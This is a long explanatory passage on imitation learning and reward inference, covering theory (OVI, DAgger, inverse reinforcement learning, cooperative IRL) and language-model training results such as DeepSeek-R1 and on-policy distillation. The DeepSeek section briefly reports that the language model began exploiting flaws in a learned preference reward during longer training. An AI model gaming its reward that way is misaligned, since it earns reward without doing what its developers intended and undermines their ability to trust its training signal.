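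Giving more answers also reduces the number of demonstrations the learner needs to narrow down 𝓡. For an expert who is always right, Joshi and colleagues reduce the mistake bound from log₂|𝓡| to log|𝓡| / log(k + 1), where a mistake now means that all k answers are wrong. With a million rules and nine answers per question, the learner makes at most 6 mistakes instead of 19. Chakraborty and Ma prove a similar result for any expert, good or bad. For k of at least 2, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's score is below the expert's by at most

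3 log|𝓡| / (n log k) + (3 log(1/δ) + 1) / n

With a million rules, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, this is about 7.5 percentage points for two answers and 3.3 for ten.

A stricter goal requires one policy to do nearly as well as the expert under every reward function in 𝓡 at once. The faster rate of 1/ε still holds when there are two or more correct answers. However, when ε is much smaller than 1/k, increasing k beyond 2 may no longer reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

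### From one decision to many

In text generation, the learner knows where each action leads, because every new token extends the text. Joshi and colleagues can therefore treat a whole answer as one action. In most other tasks, the learner doesn't know the environment's dynamics, and it needs to know different things in advance. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) compares three assumptions for tasks with unknown dynamics and more than one decision. In the table, "enough" means that the expert data needed grows only logarithmically with the size of the learner's set, and polynomially with the horizon and the required accuracy.

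| The learner's set contains | With the log alone | With expert labels on the learner's own states |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward function | Not enough | Not enough |
| The expert's value function | Not enough | Enough (OVI) |
| The expert's policy | Enough (cloning) | Enough (DAgger) |

Knowing the reward function is not enough, because the learner must also know how to reach the states that give reward. Suppose a cart starts in one of K rooms, each with two doors. One door leads to a loading bay worth 1 point and the other to an empty yard, and the correct door varies between rooms without any pattern. The learner knows that only the bay gives points, but it still has to find the correct door in each room separately, either by asking the expert or by trying the doors. Viano and colleagues prove that some two-decision tasks with about K states require on the order of K/ε rounds of interaction,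 even if 𝓡 contains only the true reward function.

The expert's value function, Q, does include this information, because the value of opening a door depends on where it leads. Viano and colleagues start from the identity behind DAgger's analysis:

J(expert) − J(learner) = sum over decisions of E[Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, learner's action)]

The states s come from the learner's own episodes, and Q is the expected return if the expert takes over after the action. The learner matches the expert's return if its actions are worth as much as the expert's, even if the actions differ.

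### Matching value without matching actions

Viano and colleagues' algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), learns a policy for one decision at a time, in order. For each decision, it does the following:

1. It plays the policies it has already learned for the earlier decisions, and asks the expert for an action in every state this leads to.
2. It starts with a policy that chooses every action with equal probability.
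3. As in SPOIL, Moulin and colleagues' offline algorithm, a critic picks the value function that rates the expert's actions furthest above the learner's.
4. The learner multiplies the probability of each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is the critic's rating and η is a step size, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

It repeats the last two steps many times and keeps the average of the resulting policies.

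Suppose a cart can go left or right at a fork. Each branch leads to a junction where one turn earns a point and the other earns nothing. At the left junction, turn A earns the point in both versions of the task. At the right junction, A earns it in one version and B in the other. The expert knows the version and would turn correctly at either junction, but it always goes left at the fork. The learner's set contains two value functions, one for each version. Both assign a value of 1 to going left and to going right at the fork, because the expert would earn the point either way.

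Neither value function favours the expert's choice at the fork, so OVI continues to go left and right equally often. Half its practice runs therefore reach the right-hand junction, where the expert's label shows which turn is correct. The final policy earns almost the full point, like the expert, although in half its episodes it takes a route the expert never takes.

Viano and colleagues observed the same effect in a larger artificial task with many equally good policies. OVI's return approached the expert's much faster than DAgger's did. DAgger's episodes moved closer to the expert's because it was learning to reproduce the expert's actions, while OVI's episodes stayed at a constant distance from the expert's.

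To get within ε of the expert's return, OVI needs a number of labels of order

H⁵ R⁴ log|A| log|𝓠| / ε⁴

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where R is the most reward an episode can pay, |A| the number of actions and 𝓠 the learner's set of value functions. The expert's policy can be as complicated as we like, since the bound doesn't involve any set of policies. However, the dependence on H and ε is steep. Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by 16. A variant reduces the number of labels to order H³R² log|𝓠|/ε², but the learner still needs practice runs in proportion to 1/ε⁴.

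A value function can be much simpler than the corresponding policy. In one of Viano and colleagues' examples, the learner observes a string of n bits, such as a black-and-white image with n pixels. The expert chooses between two equally good actions according to an arbitrary function of the bits, while a third action is unsafe. Any set that contains all these expert policies needs at least 2ⁿ − n − 1 bits to specify one of its members, even approximately. For 20 pixels, that is over a million bits. A set of value functions with two adjustable numbers is enough, because the values don't depend on which of the two good actions the expert picks. The example shows only that the expert's policy is hard to represent, since always taking the same good action would also be optimal.

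If the expert is optimal, an engineer can again turn a small set of policies into an equally small set of value functions by giving the maximum value to every action the expert might take and zero to every other action. OVI still works with these values, even though they aren't the true ones. The conversion fails if the expert makes mistakes. The cart's expert that took the correct turn at 90% of its 100 junctions sometimes took the wrong one, so both turns would get the maximum value. OVI would then choose between them at random and earn 50 points instead of 90.

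### Experiments with small learners

Viano and colleagues tested these ideas on four simulated control tasks. Each expert was a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners also had two hidden layers, with 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units in each. Narrower networks can represent fewer functions, so the researchers could examine what happens as the expert's policy becomes harder to represent. The offline methods received 10 expert episodes, and the interactive methods received 10 rounds of expert labels on their own episodes. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times.

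With 64 units per layer, cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks, but both got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did best across the range of widths and still performed well with only 2 units per layer. SPOIL, which uses only the log, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, especially in CartPole and Acrobot, which involve balancing or swinging jointed poles.

DAgger also had expert labels on its own episodes, and SPOIL also used value functions, so neither feature alone explains OVI's advantage. In these experiments, OVI used a single network for every decision, whereas the theorem requires a separate policy for each. The tasks were small, and Viano and colleagues have not tested the method on language models.

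### Why a log is not enough

In the fork example, a learner with only the log never sees the junction on the right and has no information about which version of the task it is in. Its value functions give it no reason to avoid going right, so it goes right half the time and has to guess which way to turn. However it guesses, its probabilities of error in the two versions add up to 1. In at least one version, it therefore guesses wrong with probability at least 1/2 and loses at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a point on average.

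Viano and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 proves this loss for a pair of tasks with three states and no randomness in the environment. However many demonstrations the learner gets, it loses at least 1/4 of a point in one of the two tasks, so its loss can't go to zero in both. The theorem covers offline learners that compute their action probabilities from a weighted sum of value functions, using a formula that treats equally valued actions alike. These include SPOIL, when its set is guaranteed to contain only the expert's value function, and IQ-Learn, a popular practical method. The theorem doesn't cover cloning, and at the fork a clone needs only one demonstration to go left and then take turn A.

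Theorem 4.1 applies to every offline learner, including cloning, but establishes a weaker kind of failure. For some two-decision tasks, a learner needs on the order of K/ε demonstrations to get within ε of the expert, where K is roughly the number of states, even if the learner's set contains only two value functions. Suppose, for example, that there are K forks instead of one. At each fork, one branch leads to a junction that the expert always uses and the other to a junction that it never uses, and which branch is which follows no pattern. A clone can copy the expert at forks in the log. At any other fork, averaged over the possible layouts, a learner reaches the unused junction half the time and takes the wrong turn there half the time. As with the 100 warehouse aisles, 100 demonstrations miss about 37% of 100 equally likely forks, so the average loss is about 0.09 of a point, and it shrinks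 towards zero as the log grows. This loss comes from a shortage of data rather than constant sub-optimality, and one expert label at the unused junction would remove it.

SPOIL can succeed offline under its own, stronger assumption that the set contains every policy's value function, not just the expert's. This allows it to use the same identity with the two roles exchanged:

J(expert) − J(learner) = sum over decisions of E[Q′(s, expert's action) − Q′(s, learner's action)]

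The states now come from the expert's logged episodes, while Q′ assumes that the learner takes over after the action. If the learner would take the wrong turn at the right-hand junction, Q′ is 0 for going right and 1 for going left. When the set includes that function, the critic can detect that the expert's choice was better, and the learner shifts towards going left. The log contains enough information for the learner to avoid the unfamiliar junction, but not to learn what to do there.

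SPOIL can also work with only the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and the demonstrations cover the states the learner might reach. An expert who sometimes went right at the fork would provide this coverage. Viano and colleagues doubt that the condition is easy to meet in practice.

A task with a single decision has no later steps, so every policy has the same value function, the reward itself. SPOIL's assumption is then the same as Joshi and colleagues'. They estimate that SPOIL would need on the order of 1/ε⁴ demonstrations in this setting, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which grows with the length of the text. The weighted vote needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations for any expert and 1/ε for an expert who is always right.

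Choosing one token at a time takes less computation than choosing a whole answer at once. The weighted vote has to find the highest-scoring answer among all possible texts, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. OVI would instead make 100 separate choices among 50,000 tokens. But it needs an expert who can continue the learner's own unfinished answers, and a model that can represent the expert's probability of reaching a correct answer from each of them.

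## Inferring the teacher's goal from its behaviour

The weighted vote and OVI require an engineer to supply a small set of reward or value functions in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from the demonstrations and searches for a reward function that explains them. The reward is useful partly because it often describes a task more briefly than a policy does and still applies when circumstances change. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. Traffic is different every time, so repeating a driver's exact path would not work, but a preference for keeping a safe distance would still apply.

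### Rewards that explain a policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the learner knows where every action leads and what the expert does in every state, and that rewards depend only on the state. Write V(s) for the total reward the expert's policy would collect from state s onwards. A reward function explains the expert if, for every state s and every other action a,

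E[V(next state) | s, expert's action] ≥ E[V(next state) | s, a]

The condition does not include the reward for the current state, because the learner collects that reward whichever action it takes. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this condition from the standard definition of an optimal policy.

Suppose a cart reaches a fork with a loading bay on the left and a yard on the right, and the expert always goes left. Any reward function that values the bay at least as much as the yard makes that choice optimal. The bay could be worth 1 point and the yard 0, the bay 100 and the yard 99, or both 0. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

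To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward function that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this rule assigns 1 to the bay and −1 to the yard. A linear program can find this reward function quickly, but it is still a guess, because nothing in the log indicates that the yard is harmful rather than merely worthless.

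Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Watching an optimal expert in more environments can remove other ambiguity, since an expert who goes to the yard when the bay is closed reveals how the yard compares with the remaining options. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study experts who choose actions randomly but favour better ones by an amount that depends on how much better they are. The paper shows that observing such an expert in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can be enough to recover its reward function up to a constant.

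### Matching the expert without finding its reward

A learner can match the expert's return without knowing which reward function is correct. Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions and time spent in each lane. Let μ be the list of a policy's average feature totals over an episode and w the list of weights. The return is then w · μ, the sum of each total multiplied by its weight. Two policies with the same average totals therefore have the same return, whatever the weights.

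The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Guess a reward function by finding the weights under which the expert outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the guessed reward.
5. Calculate the new policy's totals, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

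For example, a warehouse robot might have three ways to spend an episode. It can mostly deliver (10 parcels delivered and 2 sorted), mostly sort (2 delivered and 10 sorted) or stand idle. The expert averages 4 deliveries and 2 sorted parcels. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version of step 2, which keeps track of a mixture of the policies found so far and sets the weights to the expert's totals minus the mixture's. Starting from the idle policy, it runs as follows:

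| Round | Mixture's totals (delivered, sorted) | Distance from expert | Guessed reward per parcel (delivered, sorted) | Best policy for the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 4.47 | 4, 2 | Mostly deliver |
| 2 | 4.23, 0.85 | 1.18 | −0.23, 1.15 | Mostly sort |
| 3 | 3.95, 1.99 | 0.05 | (stop) | |

The second guess penalises deliveries, although the expert makes more deliveries than anything else. This does no harm, because a guess only has to produce a policy that brings the mixture closer to the expert's totals. If the absolute values of the true weights sum to at most 1, the final mixture's return is within 0.05 points of the expert's.

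The mixture picks one of its policies at the start of each episode. It must pick the idle one about half the time, or its totals would be higher than the expert's. Alternatively, the designer can inspect the policies and choose one. At least one does nearly as well as the expert or better under the true reward, but recognising it takes knowledge that the log does not contain.

Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of features, k, but not on the number of states. To get within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

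m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

demonstrations, where γ is the discount factor. With 64 features, a tolerance of 10% of the maximum return and δ = 5%, that is about 100,000.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, a few of which gave rewards. Their learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A clone that copied the recorded action in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more. Two other clones, restricted to one rule per region, never matched the expert because such rules could not represent its policy. However, the apprenticeship learner also knew the grid's dynamics and could calculate the best policy for any reward, while the clones used only the recorded demonstrations.

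In a driving simulator, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions, the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible, and another stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars. The learner reproduced all five. The weight it inferred for collisions was −0.077 for the nice style, 0.234 for the nasty one and 0.009 for the middle-lane one. These weights make sense, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

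### Using the sign of each feature

A learner that matches the expert's totals can't do much worse than the expert, but it can't do much better either. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the upper limit by assuming that the engineer knows whether each feature helps or hurts. Every feature is written so that more of it is better, so the weights are never negative. They add up to 1 but are otherwise unknown.

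The learner then plays a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It chooses a mixture of policies, and an opponent chooses the weights that make its advantage over the expert as small as possible. The best advantage it can guarantee is

v* = max over mixtures of min over w of [w · μ(learner) − w · μ(expert)]

By the minimax result given earlier, v* equals the smallest shortfall the expert could have under any allowed weights, so it can't be negative.

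In the warehouse, suppose the learner mostly delivers in a share p of episodes and mostly sorts in the rest. It makes 8p − 2 more deliveries than the expert and sorts 8 − 8p more parcels. The opponent puts all the weight on whichever advantage is smaller, so the learner does best by making them equal, with p = 0.625. It then delivers 7 parcels and sorts 5, which is 3 more of each than the expert, so v* = 3. The table compares returns under several possible weights.

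| Weights (delivered, sorted) | Expert | Matching the expert's totals | Syed and Schapire's mixture | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| 0, −1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 0 |

The learner gains exactly 3 points in each of the first three rows without knowing the weights. In the last row, sorting is harmful, so the engineer had the sign wrong and the learner does worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire advise an engineer who is unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. If every feature appears in both forms, v* is zero and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. This is consistent with the earlier argument that no improvement is certain when any reward is possible.

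Their algorithm finds the mixture by repeated play. It starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers each feature's weight according to how well that policy does on it compared with the expert, so the learner's weakest features count for more in the next round. The final mixture chooses among the policies from all the rounds with equal probability. The number of rounds grows with log k, compared with k log k for Abbeel and Ng's method. Joshi and colleagues note that the same approach works for single answers, though their weighted vote needs fewer demonstrations when the expert is always right.

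Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in another driving simulator, with features that marked speed as good and collisions and leaving the road as bad. One demonstrator drove at top speed and didn't try to avoid collisions, hitting other cars 1.1 times per second. Abbeel and Ng's method did the same, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Abbeel and Ng's method copied its 2.23 collisions per second, but Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. It did the same without any demonstrations, so its improvement over the second demonstrator probably came from the features being marked as good or bad rather than from the demonstrations.

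### Preferences and mistakes

Without an assumption about how behaviour relates to goals, a learner cannot tell whether an action reflects what a person wants or a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. If a shopping assistant sees someone pay extra for chocolate after reading a high number, it could conclude that the person loves chocolate or that the number influenced them. The assistant could predict every purchase correctly and still not know which explanation is right.

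To separate this problem from a shortage of data, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows exactly what the person does in every state. Three simple explanations then fit any behaviour:

- The person has no preferences and follows a fixed routine.
- The person gains a point for each action they actually take, and always chooses the action that gains the most.
- The person loses a point for each action they actually take, and always chooses the action that loses the most.

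Under the first explanation, a learner that tried to serve the person could do anything. Under the second, it would copy the person exactly, as cloning does. Under the third, it would avoid everything the person does.

All three are close to the shortest possible explanation, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation most of us would accept is longer. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including why this one seems to affect people more for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and that one person may change from one occasion to the next. The results on simplicity also assume that the length of an explanation is measured in a "reasonable" programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one.

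Without any assumption about how people plan, the possible loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that for every policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could. For example, suppose one of two turns is worth 1 point and the other −1, but it is unknown which is which. Always taking the same turn could lose 2 points compared with the best choice. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average, and no other policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

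People constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

### When an inferred reward does worse than a copy

Many methods assume that people are "noisily rational", meaning they choose better actions more often but not always. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a probabilistic method for noisy and imperfect demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) calculated a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one. Both approaches can allow for random slips, but an expert who keeps making the same mistake can mislead them.

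A common form of the assumption makes the probability of each action proportional to e^Q. When the expert takes the wrong turn, B, at 60% of junctions, the learner infers that B is worth log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, more than A. If the learner then maximises this inferred reward, it always takes B and earns nothing, as does a clone that always takes its most probable action. Both do worse than a faithful clone, which takes A at 40% of junctions.

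An inferred reward can also fail when the expert makes no mistakes. Suppose a trip earns 10 points for each metre per second of speed, but above 4 metres per second the parcel falls off and the trip loses 100 points. The expert's cart can only reach 3 metres per second, so the expert always drives at that speed and never drops a parcel. A reward of 10 points per metre per second, with no penalty for dropping the parcel, fits the log perfectly. On the same cart, a learner that maximises this reward earns 30 points per trip, like the expert. On a cart that can go faster than 4 metres per second, the learner would drive at top speed and drop the parcel.

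The company then buys a cart that can reach 6 metres per second. The learner drives at full speed, drops the parcel and scores 60 − 100 = −40. A clone continues to drive at 3 metres per second and earns 30. The best policy would drive at 4 and earn 40. The original reason for inferring a reward was to apply it in new circumstances, but doing so can make a wrong reward more harmful.

Matching the expert's feature totals is not always safe either. If speed is the only feature, the learner can match the expert's average speed by driving at 6 metres per second on half its trips and standing still on the rest, but it then averages −20 points. This is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, because the possible loss grows with the largest part of the reward that the features leave out, which here is the 100-point penalty.

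Paul Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes a similar failure in a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The reward that best distinguishes the human's play from the learner's may then be "collect the star". A learner trained on that reward might score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing normally. Christiano suggests that the demonstrator inspect the inferred reward and change how they play, in this case by not collecting stars.

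### Learning what someone else wants

Even a perfect copy of the teacher's behaviour can fail to achieve the teacher's goal. Suppose someone makes coffee every morning, takes it to their desk and drinks it. A robot that copies each step makes a coffee for itself, and the person still has none. Inferring the person's reward function is not enough, because a robot that adopted it as its own would also try to get itself coffee. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) propose giving the robot the fixed objective of maximising the person's reward and letting it learn what that reward is.

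"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes inferring a teacher's goal as a game between two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns the reward parameters, written θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. At every step, both players see the current state and choose an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate incentive for either.

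An expert working alone may be a poor teacher. Someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible doesn't show a robot where the spare supplies are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long. A person who wanted the robot's help in future would do better to explain the steps and let it practise, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. A human who ignored the robot's items would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

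Suppose θ = 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the human makes two staples, they earn 1.02. The robot infers that θ is below 0.5, so its expected value is 0.25, and makes 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If the human instead makes one of each, they earn 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. The human loses 0.02 points on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

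Making one of each gives a total of 51, making two paperclips gives 92θ, and making two staples gives 92(1 − θ). The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A robot that expects this strategy should still respond the same way. So acting as a lone expert is not the human's best strategy, even when the robot is designed to learn from lone experts.

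The researchers tested the idea in a simulation where rewards varied across a grid. In the first half of each episode, a simulated human steered the robot while it inferred the reward using Ziebart and colleagues' method. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone. The expert demonstrator took the route with the highest reward. The teaching demonstrator chose a route by maximising

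reward along the route − η × (distance between the route's feature totals and the totals typical of the true reward)²

where η sets the importance of teaching. In one example with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other. The teacher visited both.

Across 500 randomly chosen sets of reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot lost less reward and estimated the reward more accurately after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be moderately rational. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the route, while one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many reward functions that made the same route optimal.

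Since the demonstrators were algorithms, the experiment doesn't show that people teach this way, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to do so. The optimal strategies in their theory also assume that the human and the robot can agree on a plan before the human learns θ. Their paper leaves open how a real person and a robot would reach compatible strategies.

Finding optimal strategies also took too much computation for all but small problems. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and removed the assumption that the human is rational. In the larger problems this made solvable, the human's strategy still included teaching, and the robot earned more reward for the human by interpreting the human's actions as teaching. But the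 robot still needs an assumption about how those actions reflect the reward.

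## Imitation and reward training in language models

Developers train language models to copy text and to produce text that earns a reward, often applying the two methods to the same model in turn. Several teams have measured what each method contributes.

### Three ways to train on text

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model on example responses to prompts. Like other next-token prediction, it is behavioural cloning. The model learns to imitate a person or a teacher model by minimising log loss on the tokens they wrote.

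In reinforcement learning on checked answers, the model writes its own responses, and an automatic check rewards the correct ones. The check might compare the final number with a known answer or run a program against tests. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each question and scores response i by

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

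Training makes responses with positive scores more probable and those with negative scores less probable. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one correct response in about 15% of groups of 16.

On-policy distillation, which came up earlier as a way to train small models, also uses the student's own text, but a teacher model grades every token. In the version described by the AI company Thinking Machines in *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), the penalty for a token is

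log(student's probability for the token) − log(teacher's probability for the token)

given the same preceding text. If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If the teacher would have given it 0.8, the penalty is −0.47, which is a small reward. The method takes its main idea from DAgger.

| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | Target |
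|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A person or teacher | On every token | The writer's behaviour |
| Reinforcement learning on checked answers | The student | One mark per response | Correct answers |
| On-policy distillation | The student | On every token | The teacher's behaviour |

Only reinforcement learning has a target that doesn't depend on another writer, so a writer's shortfall doesn't limit what it can reach.

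### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output and reported that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, using models of 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters and between 0.3 and 150 million tokens of imitation data. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. Their narrow dataset contained about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of questions about facts found in Wikipedia.

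Crowd workers compared the imitators with ChatGPT without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitators' responses as equal or better. The scores on Natural Questions were much less favourable:

| Fine-tuning data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad imitation | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow imitation | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The imitation models had learned its style but little of its knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also did so 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after fine-tuning on 150 million tokens. A second response from ChatGPT matched the first 83% of the time. More imitation data did not improve factual knowledge, coding or problem solving, but a larger base model did.

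Part of this gap is consistent with the theory of imitation from finite data. A fact missing from the demonstrations is like a warehouse aisle they never covered. The narrow dataset helped because it covered the right kind of fact. The experiment therefore doesn't establish constant sub-optimality. Gudibande and colleagues thought a far larger and more varied dataset might close the gap, but doubted that collecting one was feasible.

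Broad imitation made the models worse, and missing facts do not explain the decline. Gudibande and colleagues suggest that the conversational training data conflicts with the benchmark's format. They also repeat other researchers' warning that a student copying answers it has no basis for learns to guess confidently. This resembles cloning an expert with privileged information, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply, because the question determines the answer and a student with enough data and capacity could learn each fact.

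### Training on reward alone

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that a model can learn to reason without copying solutions. The company trained R1-Zero from a base model with GRPO and no supervised fine-tuning, using rewards that depended only on the final answer and the format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training. The model's responses became longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives.

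DeepSeek's researchers skipped fine-tuning because they suspected that human solutions leave out steps such as reflection and verification. A polished proof doesn't show the dead ends its writer ran into, just as the expert who already knew the prize's location never demonstrated looking behind the doors.

However, R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek alternated between imitation and reward training. The table shows accuracy on the AIME, scores on an instruction-following test (IF-Eval), and how often a judge prefers the model's responses (AlpacaEval 2.0).

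| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and other text | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with mixed rewards | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

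Reinforcement learning on reasoning added 15 points on the AIME between Dev1 and Dev2 but barely changed instruction following. The last stage raised the AlpacaEval score by 25 points, using a learned model of people's preferences as part of the reward. DeepSeek used this preference reward only in the final 400 steps because the language model began to exploit its flaws when trained on it for longer. For tasks without a reliable check, such as creative writing, DeepSeek still depended on supervised examples.

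### Distilling the trained model

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller open models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. For one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, it also ran reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, which allows a comparison from the same starting point:

| Training of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
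|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Fine-tuning on R1's output | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

Copying did better on all three tests, but the teacher, R1, was a 671-billion-parameter model that owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning. Copying took little computation to pass on a skill that reward training had already found. The copy still scored below R1's 79.8% on the AIME. Limited capacity, too few samples and compounding errors could each explain this gap, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

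It also does not show why distillation succeeded here after the disappointing results of 2023. The base models were stronger, the data included long worked reasoning, and the tests concentrated on mathematics and programming; any of these differences could have contributed. The split between skill and knowledge may partly remain. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored 33.8% on the graduate-level science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 49.9%.

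### Grading the student's own text

On-policy distillation directly addresses compounding errors. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen3's developers, who started with a distilled student model that scored 55.0% on the AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the student's score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

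In the company's own replication, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on 400,000 prompts raised its score to 60%, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. This estimate is extrapolated from a trend and assumes that progress doesn't stall.

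The theory of compounding errors predicts an advantage of this kind when the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. One of Thinking Machines' examples shows that a teacher may instead continue a mistaken argument. The student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for melting. The teacher penalised the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the text before it.

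Other theorems could also explain part of on-policy distillation's advantage. Fine-tuning uses log loss, which can lead to a worse student than necessary when no available student matches the teacher (the C_apx barrier), while on-policy distillation uses a different loss. Since the two methods differ in both the loss and the source of the text, the measurements don't show how much each difference matters.

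The advantage over reinforcement learning comes from more detailed feedback, since a pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit of information, however long the response, while the teacher grades every token. To test this, Thinking Machines first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the teacher for the base model it had started from. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and needed 50 to 100 times less computation. But the comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, which found a successful strategy by trial and error.

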